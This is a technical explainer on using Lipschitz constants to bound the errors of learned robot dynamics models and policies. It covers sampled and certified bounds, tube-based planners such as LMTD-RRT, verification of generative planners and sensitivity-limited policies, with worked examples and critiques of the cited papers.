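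Changing the variables one at a time can also hide how they affect each other. Suppose the current and stored states have the same position, but their speeds differ by 1 metre per second. One millisecond later, the positions are 1 mm apart. The paper's check for position omits this millimetre because it multiplies the estimated constant only by the initial difference in position, which is zero. The omission is small at the wing controller's rate of 1,000 steps per second, but it grows with the length of the step. The equations of motion may also be wrong, and a finite difference calculated from them would not reveal the error.

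Another option is to divide the region into grid cells and use the largest sampled slope in each cell as that cell's constant. The constant is then large only where the function is steep. Sampling is also more likely to catch a short steep stretch, because both points of a pair come from the same cell. With 100 cells and 10 pairs in each, the sample is again 1,000 pairs, but the chance that at least one pair has both points on the ramp that fills 1% of the interval is now at least 99.7%.

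But sampling can still miss a ramp much narrower than a cell. If the ramp fills a tenth of a cell, there is only about a 10% chance that any of 10 pairs has both points on it. Smaller cells would help, but their number rises steeply with the number of variables. Ten divisions per variable give 10 cells for one variable, a million for six and a trillion for 12. Many cells will then contain too few samples for a useful estimate. To allow more mobility, some designs use a high percentile of the slopes in a cell instead of the maximum, which lowers the estimate further.

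### Certified bounds from a network's weights

Sampling cannot prove a bound for unsampled points. For a neural network, engineers can use the network's weights to calculate a *certified* bound, which provably holds for every input in the region.

Each layer of a typical network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, then applies a function called the activation to each resulting number. A common activation is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The matrix's Lipschitz constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Because the constants of chained functions multiply, the product of all the layers' spectral norms is a global bound for the network. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) says this bound takes little computation but is typically loose.

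The product of the layer norms is a loose bound because different layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a norm of 2, so the product is 4. But the two layers together return every positive number unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten layers alternating in this way, the product is 1,024 and the true constant is still 1.

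Even this calculation can slightly underestimate the bound. The usual way to find a spectral norm is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction the matrix stretches most. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so a proof must include an allowance for the error that remains when the iteration stops early.

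*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* classifies the main alternatives as follows:

| Method | How it works | Region | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqLip | Takes into account how the directions of greatest stretch line up between layers | Global | Yes |
| LipSDP | Describes the activations by quadratic inequalities and solves a matrix optimisation problem | Global | Yes |
| Fast-Lip | Bounds the slope using the pattern of active and inactive ReLU units | Local | Yes |
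| Mixed-integer programming | Encodes the ReLU units exactly | Local | Yes, and exact, but only for small networks |
| CLEVER | Applies extreme-value theory to sampled slopes | Local | No |

CLEVER uses the same statistical idea as Knuth and colleagues' estimator. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that CLEVER works for large networks and often gives tight estimates, but provides no formal certificate. LipSDP and mixed-integer programming offer much stronger guarantees but require considerably more computation.

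Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every large network. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) therefore derives closed-form global bounds, which a computer can evaluate directly, for networks that are too large for matrix optimisation.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) is the more useful recent development for robots. It calculates certified bounds for a stated input region. It starts from the same kind of matrix optimisation as LipSDP but builds up the bound from parts of the network, because a single large problem scales poorly. It also allows a separate range of slopes for each unit. A ReLU unit's slope is 1 if its input stays positive throughout the region and 0 if its input stays negative. Only a unit whose input can change sign needs the full range from 0 to 1. A smaller region has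 fewer such units, so the bound becomes tighter.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* reports that its bounds remain strict upper bounds and that, for small enough regions, they approach the value given by the network's exact derivatives. No valid bound for the region can be lower than that value. The method is therefore well suited to a small tube. A wide tube lets more units change sign, which loosens the bound.

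In 2020, Knuth and colleagues considered a tight certified bound for their learned models, but the method did not scale to networks as large as theirs. The quadrotor's network, for example, had a single hidden layer with 4,000 units. They therefore used the statistical estimator for the networks as well.

Certifying a Lipschitz constant for the learned dynamics model doesn't bound the constant of the model's error, because the error also depends on the real robot, whose exact dynamics are unknown. If engineers know a constant for the true dynamics, they can add it to the model's constant to bound the error's constant, but this bound is often too large to be useful. Over a short time step, a robot's state barely changes, so the true dynamics and a good model of them may each have a constant of about 1. The sum is then about 2, even if the error hardly varies. Knuth and colleagues' method requires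 the error's constant to be below 1, so it would fail with this bound.

Certified bounds can still replace the estimates for two of that method's three constants, because those two describe only the learned model. If engineers estimated only the error's constant, the probability that all three are high enough would rise from about 93% to 97.5%, subject to the estimator's limits.

### The region, the constant and the tube

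A local constant makes the tube calculation circular, as does a local limit on the model's error. L depends on the region, the tube depends on L, and the tube must fit inside the region.

Koulong and Pakniyat (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Safety via Tube-Based Tightened Exponential Barrier Functions*, encounter this problem with groups of robots that follow a leader. Each robot has a feedback controller that pulls it back towards its plan. With suitably scaled errors, the tube's radius is

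w/(κ − L),

where w is the largest disturbance, κ is the strength of the controller's pull and L is the local constant of the robot's own dynamics. The formula requires κ to be larger than L, and the radius grows without limit as L approaches κ. The scaling matters because the published formula omits a factor from the weighting of the errors. In some scalings this factor is larger than 1, and the formula then gives too small a tube.

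Koulong and Pakniyat suggest starting with a conservative upper bound on L, calculating the tube, and then repeatedly refining both over the smaller region obtained. To see how this can work, take a robot with κ = 3 per second and disturbances of up to 15 cm per second. Suppose L is 1 + 5r per second in a region that extends r metres from the plan:

| Radius of region | L | Radius of tube | Does the tube fit? |
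|---|---|---|---|
| 35 cm | 2.75 | 60 cm | No |
| 25 cm | 2.25 | 20 cm | Yes |
| 20 cm | 2.00 | 15 cm | Yes |
| 15 cm | 1.75 | 12 cm | Yes |
| 12 cm | 1.60 | 10.7 cm | Yes |
| 8 cm | 1.40 | 9.4 cm | No |

If the engineer starts with a 25 cm region and uses each new tube as the next region, the radius approaches 10 cm. Whenever the tube fits inside the region, the guarantee is valid for a robot that starts inside that tube, so the engineer can stop after any such step. Starting with a 35 cm region fails, even though smaller regions work, because it includes steep dynamics that the robot would never reach. An 8 cm region fails because the disturbances can push the robot out of it. If the disturbances could exceed 20 cm per second, no region would work.

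Koulong and Pakniyat do not prove that the refinement always settles. In their simulation of a leader and five followers, all distances between robots and to obstacles stayed safe, but they report neither the values of L nor any refined tubes. Four of the five followers have cubic terms in their dynamics, which, like x², have no global Lipschitz constant, so even the conservative starting value depends on the choice of region. An underestimate can also count twice, because the safety condition between two robots subtracts the tubes of both.

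Knuth and colleagues approach the same circularity from the other side, by enlarging a region that is too small. Their region consists of balls of radius r around the training points. The algorithm estimates L for the region, calculates the error bound and stops if r is larger than the bound. Otherwise it sets r slightly above the bound and tries again with the larger region. It gives up if L reaches 1. A radius is certain to be sufficient if

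r > e/(1 − L),

where e is the largest error at a training point. For e = 0.1, the radius must exceed 0.125 if L is 0.2 and 0.5 if L is 0.8. To keep L and e low, the algorithm first discards training points with unusually large errors, which also shrinks the area where the robot may plan.

The loop continues after a high estimate and stops after one that is low enough, so repeating the estimate makes the final one more likely to be too low by chance. The 97.5% probability applies to a single estimate and does not account for this selection.

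An underestimate can even produce a tube when no valid one exists. In the example with κ = 3, suppose the disturbances reach 25 cm per second, which is too fast for a valid tube in any region. If sampling gives only 80% of the true L, the same calculation converges to a radius of about 16 cm, and the tube appears to fit. With the true L for that region, the radius would be about 21 cm, so the robot could leave the region where the engineer estimated L.

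## Can a robot plan safely with a learned model inside such a tube?

In simulation, robots following plans made with learned models have stayed inside their tubes, as long as the planner kept them close to the training data. Knuth and colleagues demonstrated this with LMTD-RRT ("Learned Models in Trusted Domains" plus RRT, a common type of motion planner).

### The trusted domain

The planner relies on the learned model only for states and commands inside its trusted domain, the balls of radius r around training points described in the previous section. There, the model's error is at most

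ε = L · b + e,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the model's error, b is the largest distance from any point in the domain to the nearest training point, and e is the largest error at a training point. The one-dimensional example from the first section gives 0.1919 × 0.3633 + 0.1161 ≈ 0.186. More data would shrink only b. Since e makes up 62% of the bound in this example, even unlimited data could reduce it by at most 38% unless the model also fitted the data better.

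The bound does not hold outside the domain. If the model predicts a state just inside the edge, the real robot may end up just outside, so the planner keeps a distance of ε from the edge. Checking this distance against the combined shape of thousands of balls is difficult, but it is enough to find one training point within r − ε of the planned state and command, because everything within ε of them then lies in that point's ball.

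This shortcut works only if r is larger than ε, which is why L must be below 1. Increasing r by 1 cm can increase b by 1 cm and therefore ε by L cm, so if L is 1 or more, ε can grow as fast as r.

### Returning to the plan in one step

LMTD-RRT uses a learned model of the form

g(x, u) = g₀(x) + g₁(x) · u,

where x is the state, u is the command, g₀ predicts the motion without a command and g₁ describes the command's effect. At every step, the robot measures its actual state and solves this equation for the command that leads to the next planned state. According to the model, the robot then lands exactly on the plan. In reality it misses by at most ε, and it repeats the calculation at the next step. Old errors do not accumulate, so the tube's radius is ε however long the path is.

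The equation has one line for each state variable, so the robot needs at least as many independent commands as state variables. A robot arm with one velocity command per joint meets this requirement if its state consists of the joint angles. A car doesn't, because it cannot move sideways to cancel a sideways error.

Corrections also use up part of the command range. Suppose each step changes a robot's position by 0.2 times the command, commands can be at most 1, and the error bound ε is 0.1. Cancelling the largest error takes an extra command of 0.5, so the plan can only use commands up to 0.5. A loose error bound therefore makes the robot plan slower motions as well as stay farther from obstacles. In general, the planner calculates how much of the command range to reserve from the Lipschitz constants of g₀ and g₁, which limit how much the model can change between the planned state and the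 actual one.

The published proof has a gap at this point. The error bound must hold for the robot's actual state and command, but the planner allows for a combined change of only ε. In the example, the state may change by 0.1 and the command by 0.5, which could take the robot out of the trusted domain. The gap matters less if the actual errors, and therefore the corrections, are small.

### How the planner builds a path

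An RRT, or rapidly-exploring random tree, searches for a path by growing a tree of reachable states from the start. LMTD-RRT adds states as follows:

1. Choose a random state within r − ε of a training state, and find the nearest state already in the tree.
2. Try random commands from that tree state. Discard a command if it and the state are not within r − ε of a training point.
3. Predict the next state with the learned model.
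4. Discard the result if the one-step correction might not exist or might exceed the command limits.
5. Discard it if the new state is too far from the training data, or if a ball of radius ε around it contains an unsafe state.
6. Add the remaining state that is closest to the goal, and stop once the tree comes close enough to the goal.

The real robot then ends up within ε of the plan's last state. A further check ensures that it can stay there. The guarantee requires all three estimated Lipschitz constants to be high enough, and the joint probability of that, calculated earlier, is about 93%. The guarantee covers the robot's position only at the time steps, so a fast robot would also need the buffer for gaps between waypoints.

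### Results against a planner without the checks

Knuth and colleagues compared LMTD-RRT with an RRT that left out the checks on training data and corrections. For the first two systems, they also tried this baseline with a model trained on the full dataset and counted the smaller of the two errors.

| Simulated system | Runs | Tube radius | Worst deviation, LMTD-RRT | Worst deviation, baseline |
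|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two state variables | 70 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.21 |
| Quadrotor, six state variables | 100 | 0.134 | 0.008 or 0.011 | 153.26 |
| Seven-joint arm, no obstacles | 25 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.265 |
| Seven-joint arm, with obstacles | 20 | 0.111 | 0.107 | Not reported |

Every run with LMTD-RRT stayed inside its tube. The two-variable system had 9,000 training points from an L-shaped region, and the baseline's plans could cut across the area without data. The quadrotor had 9 million training points, all near hovering flight. The quadrotor model was simpler than most real drones, with six commands for three position coordinates and three angles. The arm's training data came from expert movements and small random changes to them, with 2,475 points for the first test and 15,266 for the second.

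The corrections were essential in the two-variable system. LMTD-RRT's plans ended an average of 0.039 from the goal with them and 12.4 without them. But corrections raised the average largest deviation of the baseline's quadrotor plans from 4.3 to 10.6, because outside the trusted domain the robot was calculating them from a badly wrong model.

The checks did not always slow down planning. Sampling near the training data narrowed the search, so LMTD-RRT took about 100 seconds to produce a quadrotor plan, while the baseline took 15 minutes. For the arm without obstacles, LMTD-RRT took 1.6 seconds and the baseline took 0.17. Knuth and colleagues suspect that the baseline was faster there because it exploited errors in the model.

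In a separate test with obstacles, the quadrotor planner ran with 500 random seeds, and none of the flights collided. If the flights were independent, the collision rate in that scene would be below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. In the arm's obstacle test, none of the 20 runs collided, whereas the baseline's plan drove the arm into the table.

### How much of the tube was unnecessary?

The paper gives two values for the quadrotor's worst deviation, 0.008 in its table and 0.011 in its text, without explaining the difference. The tube's radius was about 17 times the first value and 12 times the second, so the tube was much wider than these flights needed.

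Suppose the positions are in metres and the drone fits inside a sphere 30 cm across. Because of this excess, the planner needs an opening of about 57 cm, although 33 cm would have been enough for every recorded flight. It would reject a 45 cm window and take a detour, or find no plan if the window were the only way through.

Gaps in the training data probably account for much of the excess. The bound has to cover the middle of the largest gap, even if the drone mostly flies closer to the data. Nine million points spread over the quadrotor model's 12 inputs are equivalent to a grid with fewer than four points per input. Halving the distance between points would take 4,096 times as much data.

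The other tubes had much less room to spare. The worst deviation reached 93% of the radius in the two-variable system and 96% for the arm among obstacles. If an engineer had halved every tube because of the quadrotor results, both systems would have left their tubes.

### Robots with fewer commands than states

*Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021) removed the requirement that the robot have at least as many commands as state variables. Its planner, LMTCD-RRT, replaces the one-step correction with a contracting controller, which reduces deviations gradually. This works only if some controller can make deviations shrink exponentially in the region of interest.

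LMTCD-RRT also replaces the single error bound with one that varies by location. For each training point, it multiplies L by the distance to that point and adds the model's error there, then takes the smallest result as the bound. If L is 0.2, a training point where the model's error is 0.01 gives a bound of 0.03 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.11 at a distance of 0.5. The tube therefore grows faster on paths through poorly covered regions, and the planner rejects a path if its tube touches an obstacle or leaves the trusted domain.

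As in the racing method described earlier, the possible error grows as the robot leaves its plan, which reduces the contraction rate to

λ − L · √χ · (1 + δ),

where λ is the contraction rate with a perfect model, √χ is the metric's conversion factor, as before, and δ limits how strongly the controller reacts to a deviation. The published constants for a simulated car give

0.09 − 0.006 × 5.08 × 2.01 ≈ 0.029,

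about a third of the original rate. For a simulated drone, the same formula gives about −0.06. A negative rate means that the calculated tube eventually grows exponentially, so the planner can only guarantee short plans. The real drone may still be stable, because the formula assumes the worst everywhere.

The planner requires the planned state and command to be close enough to a training point to leave room for both the tube and the largest corrective command. LMTD-RRT's check does not leave room for the corrective command.

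Chou and colleagues also describe how to choose the radius r of the balls. If r is too small, the trusted domain breaks into islands, and the planner cannot connect a start on one island to a goal on another. If r is too large, L and the model error increase, and the tube may no longer fit. Their method starts with the smallest radius that connects the data and increases it while the contraction condition still passes a statistical test. It then chooses the radius that leaves the most room under pessimistic assumptions. If the condition fails at the starting radius, the method shrinks the balls and may need more training data to reconnect the islands.

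Chou and colleagues compared the planner with four alternatives on three simulated systems: a car with four state variables, a drone with six and a rope with 22. Each had only two commands. The table lists the trials in which the system left its tube or the planner found no plan:

| Error bound | Plan stays in trusted domain? | Car, 50 trials | Drone, 65 trials | Rope, 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
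| Varies by place (LMTCD-RRT) | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average training error | Yes | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Largest training error | Yes | 0, but no plan in 19 | No plan in 65 | 6 |
| Largest training error | No | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Varies by place | No | 43 | 65 | 9 |

Using the largest training error as the bound everywhere restricted mobility without ensuring safety. The tubes became so wide that the planner found no path for the drone and none in 19 of the car's trials. For the rope, the bound was too low in places, because the error between training points can exceed the error at any of them. Varying the bound from place to place was not enough to ensure safety, because the Lipschitz constant was valid only inside the trusted domain.

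As with LMTD-RRT, the guarantee depends on statistical estimates. The car and the drone each needed five estimates, covering L, two properties of the metric, the controller's reaction and the contraction condition. If the estimates are independent and each has a 97.5% chance of being valid, the chance that all five are valid is about 88%, compared with 93% for LMTD-RRT. The rope is the most difficult system, but its ten successful trials are too few to rule out even a 25% failure rate. The method also assumes noiseless training data.

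Later work replaces some of these statistical tests with proofs. *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) verified a learned metric for a pendulum controlled by a neural network. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* did so for a quadrotor model with ten state variables. It covers a whole region at once by checking the 1,024 (2¹⁰) corners of a set that contains every possible value of the contraction condition's matrix. Training took less than ten minutes, excluding code compilation. These proofs apply to a given model of the dynamics, so engineers must bound the model's error separately.

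### Certifying paths from large generative planners

Generative planners create paths in much the same way as image generators create pictures. *SAD-Flower* (2025) describes one that still uses the Lipschitz constant of a learned dynamics model, together with a limit on the model's error, to bound how far the true trajectory can stray from the predicted one.

In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) look for a guarantee without a failure probability. Generative planners often have millions of parameters, but tools that prove bounds on a neural network's behaviour in a control loop can handle only a few hundred neurons. Their method, SaGe-MP, therefore treats one path from the planner as fixed and verifies a small neural controller that follows it, rather than verifying the planner itself. Most of the controllers had two hidden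 layers of eight neurons each.

For each time step, the verification software calculates a box that contains every state the robot could reach, given limits on its starting position and on the disturbances. If all the boxes avoid the obstacles and the last one lies inside the goal area, the path goes into a library. When the robot has to move, the planner proposes a new path, but the robot follows the most similar path in the library.

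Nath and colleagues first measured how often the planners' own paths were safe. A tracking controller helped in the drone tests, but only the certified paths were safe from the whole set of starting positions:

| Planner and robot | Paths tested | Safe without corrections | Safe with tracking controller | Certified paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, drone in a vertical plane | 126 | 78.5% | 94.4% | 100% |
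| Flow matching, drone in a vertical plane | 108 | 68.5% | 81.5% | 100% |
| Vision-language model, wheeled robot | 50 | Not reported | 16% | 100% |

The 100% applies only to paths that passed verification, because the method discards the others. It doesn't guarantee that the planner can always supply a path that passes. A larger library also helps the robot stay closer to the path the planner first proposed. If 10% of the planner's paths are close enough to the proposed one and can be certified, 30 random samples give at least a 95% chance that the library contains one of them. This calculation assumes no disturbances. A Lipschitz constant determines how close a path must be, but the safety proof doesn't need one.

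Nath and colleagues do not rely on simulations alone because simulations can miss rare collisions. In another experiment, they simulated a drone one million times and found only seven collisions, so 1,000 simulations would have had about a 0.7% chance of revealing even one. The calculated boxes overlapped the obstacle, so the method would have rejected the path. But an overlap does not prove that a collision can happen, because the boxes may include states that the robot cannot reach. With a larger network of 756 neurons, the boxes grew without limit even though the simulated trajectories stayed close together.

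The calculations are also slow. Certifying a five-second flight took about two minutes for the drone in a vertical plane and about 36 minutes for a drone with 12 state variables. The robot therefore needs its library before it sets off. If an obstacle moves, the robot can recheck the stored boxes in about 0.12 seconds, but if none of them avoids the obstacle, it has no certified path.

The guarantee also requires disturbances to stay within the stated limits. In one test, a neural network represented the drone's dynamics, and the allowed disturbance was 0.01 per step in each of three state variables. The proof applies to the real drone only if the network's error stays within those limits. Nath and colleagues assume the limits are known but mention that engineers could estimate them from data, citing LMTD-RRT's method as one option. The guarantee would then again depend on an estimated Lipschitz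 constant. The researchers also tested a wheeled robot that followed paths from a vision-language model, and it stayed inside its calculated boxes in both examples.

In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) made this kind of calculation fast enough to repeat while the robot moves. Their software runs many calculations in parallel on a graphics processor and can handle systems with up to 72 dimensions. It also trains models and controllers to keep the reachable sets small, which reduces conservatism before planning begins. During planning, the sets contain the states that the predictive model could reach from an uncertain starting state. If that model is learned, the real robot can still leave the sets because of errors that develop later, unless the calculation includes a separate allowance for them.

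## Does limiting a policy's own sensitivity make it safer?

The planners described so far keep a tube clear around a chosen motion. Engineers can also intervene earlier by training a policy that cannot respond sharply. A low Lipschitz constant keeps small observation errors from causing large command errors, but it also weakens the policy's response to real deviations.

### Copying an expert under a limit

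Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, gave this approach its basic form. Their training problem is:

minimise the average of ℓ(π(x), u) over all demonstrated pairs (x, u), subject to Lip(π) ≤ α.

Here x is a state that the expert visited, u is the expert's command there and π(x) is the learned policy's command. The function ℓ measures the difference between the two commands, and α is the largest Lipschitz constant the designer allows. The learning algorithm has access to neither the robot's dynamics nor the expert's objective.

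An algorithm solves the problem by scattering points over the region of interest, linking some of them and choosing a command for each point. The commands at two linked points may differ by at most α times the distance between the points. Commands at points without a direct link can differ by more than that, so the resulting policy may slightly exceed the limit.

The guarantee starts from ε, the largest difference between the learned and the expert's command anywhere in the region. If every state lies within δ of a demonstrated one, then

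ε ≤ (α + α*) · δ + e,

where α* is the expert's Lipschitz constant and e is the largest error at the demonstrated states. As in LMTD-RRT's error bound, the first term covers the gaps between data points, and more demonstrations tend to shrink it.

Now suppose that observation errors are at most ζ, that a command error is multiplied by at most b in its effect on the next state, and that the expert's corrections shrink deviations by a factor q at each step. If the errors are small enough to keep the robot inside the region, its distance from the expert's trajectory approaches at most

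b · (αζ + ε)/(1 − q).

This has the same form as the tube limit d/(1 − L). Lowering α shrinks αζ, but once α is below the expert's own Lipschitz constant, the policy can no longer copy the expert and ε grows.

In the first simulation in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, a vehicle follows a path, and the expert policy has a Lipschitz constant of 0.51. With a limit of 1, the learned policy copied the expert exactly, so for observation errors of up to 0.5, the sum αζ + ε is 0.51 × 0.5, or about 0.26. A limit of 0.1 reduces αζ to 0.05 but increases ε. The expert's command changes by up to 2.04 across the region, which has a radius of 2, while the limited policy's command can change by only 0.4. The limited policy's command must therefore differ from the expert's by at least 0.82 somewhere, which raises the sum to at least 0.87 and makes the guarantee more than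 three times as loose.

The policy limited to 0.1 followed the path poorly without observation errors. Adding errors hardly changed its performance but worsened that of the expert and its exact copy. A two-wheeled robot showed the same pattern, with an expert constant of 16.65 and limits of 50 and 0.5. Al Makdah and colleagues conclude that a policy can become more robust only by performing worse under normal conditions. They guarantee that the robot stays near the expert's trajectory and its target, but the guarantee does not cover obstacles.

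### When the limit is too low

Al Makdah and colleagues also point out that a controller can be robust to errors in its input without making the whole closed loop robust. In the earlier system x⁺ = 1.2x + u, for example, the command u = −kx makes the next deviation (1.2 − k)x, which is smaller than x only if k is between 0.2 and 2.2. A policy with a sensitivity limit of 0.1 cannot reach that range, so it cannot make the deviation shrink.

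No policy with a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.1 can stop the gap between two robots running it from growing. If they start a distance g apart, the dynamics stretch the gap to 1.2g in one step and the policy can take back at most 0.1g, so the gap grows by at least 10% per step. If one robot stays exactly on its plan, a second robot that starts 1 cm away is more than 30 cm off after 36 steps, enough to hit the pillar in the hospital corridor.

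A slope just above 0.2 stabilises the system but still responds badly to sensor errors. If the observed position is off by up to 1 cm, the deviation eventually stays within k/(1 − |1.2 − k|) centimetres:

| Slope k | Command error | Eventual deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 cm | Grows without limit |
| 0.25 | 0.25 cm | 5 cm |
| 0.5 | 0.5 cm | 1.7 cm |
| 1.2 | 1.2 cm | 1.2 cm |
| 2 | 2 cm | 10 cm |

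Raising the slope from 0.25 to 1.2 makes the command almost five times as sensitive to the sensor but reduces the deviation by three quarters. At a slope of 0.25, each step removes so little of the old deviation that small errors accumulate, while at 2 the robot overcorrects.

If a system multiplies deviations by a, and a command of size u has an effect of size bu, the policy's slope must exceed (a − 1)/b. A robot with weak motors (small b) therefore needs a steeper policy than one with strong motors.

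### Limiting a whole neural network

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, applied the idea to larger networks. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. Their method uses the product of the layers' norms as a global Lipschitz bound. Each layer has a trainable number that sets its norm, and the training objective includes the penalty

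λ · max(product of the norms − L, 0),

where L is the desired limit and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty vanishes once the product reaches L, so training does not make the policy any smoother than the designer asked for. A penalty cannot ensure that the product reaches L, but engineers can calculate the final product and use that as the bound.

They trained each policy on 100 expert trajectories from a simulated task and tested it with random observation errors and with errors chosen by trained attackers. The table gives the average reward, a score for walking or balancing. The last two columns use the most harmful type of error in the tests:

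| Task and error size | Limit | No errors, ordinary policy | No errors, limited policy | Worst errors, ordinary policy | Worst errors, limited policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.03 | 50 | 3,340 | 3,330 | 889 | 1,094 |
| Walker2D, 0.03 | 30 | 4,378 | 4,370 | 1,394 | 2,268 |
| Humanoid, 0.03 | 5 | 5,399 | 5,313 | 2,348 | 3,548 |
| CartPole, 0.10 | 10 | 483 | 473 | 186 | 207 |

The limited policies lost at most about 2% of the reward without errors and gained between 11% and 63% under the worst errors. A competing method, which trains against an attacker to smooth the policy locally, did about as well as ordinary cloning under the worst errors. However, results varied widely between episodes (the limited Walker2D policy averaged 2,268 with a standard deviation of 1,689), and each method had only four training runs. The limited Hopper policy still lost two thirds of its reward under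 attack.

Wu and colleagues also prove a certificate for the reward that a policy can lose to observation errors. For a policy that chooses its actions at random, the loss is at most

R/(1 − γ)² · L · ε,

where R is the largest reward per step, ε is now the size of the observation error and γ sets how much later rewards count. The total reward can never exceed R/(1 − γ), so the certificate is informative only if L · ε is below 1 − γ. In the CartPole test, L · ε was 10 × 0.1 = 1. The certificate therefore allowed the policy to lose more than all of its reward, whatever the value of γ. The measured improvement is real evidence for the method, but it does not come from the certificate.

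The certificate for policies without randomness assumes that similar states and actions lead to largely overlapping probability distributions over the next state. This assumption fails in a simulator without randomness, where the distributions don't overlap at all if the next states differ even slightly. Neither certificate covers collisions unless the designer has built them into the reward.

Wu and colleagues warn that too high a limit leaves the policy no more robust than an ordinary one, while too low a limit harms its performance when there are no errors. The useful limits in their tests ranged from 5 to 50, so a value that suits one robot may fail on another.

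### Safe controllers can change sharply between tasks

A single policy often has to handle many tasks, such as flying to different places. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor et al., 2026) studies how much the right controller changes when the task changes. Its Lipschitz constant describes the map from tasks to controllers, not the map from observations to actions.

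The theory uses the linear system

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + Dw,

where w is a disturbance. A task is a matrix Q that sets the penalty for each kind of deviation, and a fixed matrix R sets the penalty for commands. The ordinary controller minimises the average cost under random disturbances. The safe controller minimises the cost under the worst disturbances of a given total size. The theorem states that

Lip(safe) ≥ c³ / (‖A‖ · (2 + 4‖B‖² ‖R⁻¹‖)) · Lip(ordinary).

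Double bars denote a matrix's spectral norm. The number c, which is at most 1, measures how closely three directions align: the one in which deviations last longest, the one in which commands are strongest, and the one in which commands are penalized least.

A system with one state variable shows where the difference between the ordinary and safe controllers comes from. Its state follows x⁺ = 0.1x + u + w, where u is the command and w is the disturbance, and the penalty is qx² + u². The effects of random disturbances die out almost at once, so the ordinary controller barely reacts. At q = 0.05, its slope is about 0.005. The worst disturbance keeps pushing in the same direction, so the safe controller needs a slope of about 0.056 at the same q. Near q = 0, the safe controller's slope rises 11 times as fast with q as the ordinary controller's.

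The proof requires restrictive assumptions. The matrices must be symmetric and commute (the order of multiplication does not matter). At least one of the directions that determine c must have nonzero dynamics and disturbances. ‖A‖ must also be below a threshold that never exceeds about 0.41, so deviations must shrink by more than half at every step without control. This excludes the system with 1.2x. Even when these assumptions hold, the theorem does not always prove a difference. With ‖B‖ = 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1 and c = 0.9, the factor is 4.9 for ‖A‖ = 0.05 but 0.8 for ‖A‖ = 0.3. In simulated systems that broke the assumptions, the estimated constant was still consistently larger for safe controllers.

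Slutzky and colleagues then trained networks to copy safe and ordinary teachers. In a linear system with 10 state variables, the average relative squared error on new tasks was about 12.7% for the safe teacher and 0.14% for the ordinary one. They also tested a simulated quadcopter that flew to different targets, with one safe teacher that avoided forbidden cubes and another that withstood hostile forces. The copying errors were all small on familiar targets, but on new targets they were about six and eight times as large for the safe teachers as for the ordinary one. A language model that handled customer records also copied its safe teacher less well on new tasks.

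The quadcopter result is plausible, although the theory does not cover obstacles. If a target behind an obstacle moves slightly, the safe route may switch from the left side to the right, while a route that ignores the obstacle hardly changes. The experiments measured copying errors rather than collisions, and they did not test limits on a policy's Lipschitz constant. Still, they suggest that applying one limit to a network that receives both the task and the observation is risky, because the limit also restricts how much the safe response can change between tasks.

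### A predictable response near the boundary

*POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) trains a policy by reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns by trial and error to earn more reward. The method controls the policy's shape only in a buffer beside the unsafe region, where a mistake would be dangerous. It forces the network to be affine there, meaning that its output is a linear function plus a constant. Elsewhere, the network can take any shape that training produces.

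The safe states satisfy Cs ≤ d, where s is the robot's state, and the buffer is a strip just inside this boundary. The policy must keep Cs from increasing throughout the strip. An affine function on a region with flat sides reaches its largest value at a corner, so if the policy and the dynamics are both affine in the buffer, checking its corners covers every state in it. For other dynamics, the check needs an allowance for nonlinearity, which engineers can estimate from data. Underestimating this allowance would undermine the guarantee, as underestimating a Lipschitz constant would.

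An affine policy may be steep or flat, and a steep one can preserve mobility by letting the robot slow down later. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 1 metre per second and must stop approaching it by the time it reaches the buffer. If the policy's slope is at most 2 per second everywhere, the robot must begin to slow down at least 50 cm before the buffer. With a slope of 20 per second, 5 cm is enough if the motors can follow the command.

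The guarantee applies only to robots whose dynamics are not random and to constraints with a flat boundary, and only if training produces a policy that meets the conditions. The command must also act directly on the constrained quantity. A position limit qualifies if the command sets the robot's speed, but not if it sets only the acceleration, because momentum could carry the robot across the boundary. In simulations of a seven-joint arm, Bouvier and colleagues report better constraint satisfaction and higher reward than with any of the other methods they tested.

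### Choosing a limit

A low sensitivity limit is most useful for a robot that settles by itself and whose main problem is a noisy sensor. Suppose x⁺ = 0.9x + u + w, where w is an outside disturbance, the policy is u = −kx, and the sensor reads x with an error of up to 1 cm. Without disturbances, lowering the slope k from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the largest eventual deviation from 0.83 cm to 0.5 cm. If wind can also push the robot by up to 1 cm per step, the same change increases the deviation from 2.5 cm to 5.5 cm. The lower slope is better only if the largest push per step is less than a tenth of the largest sensor error.

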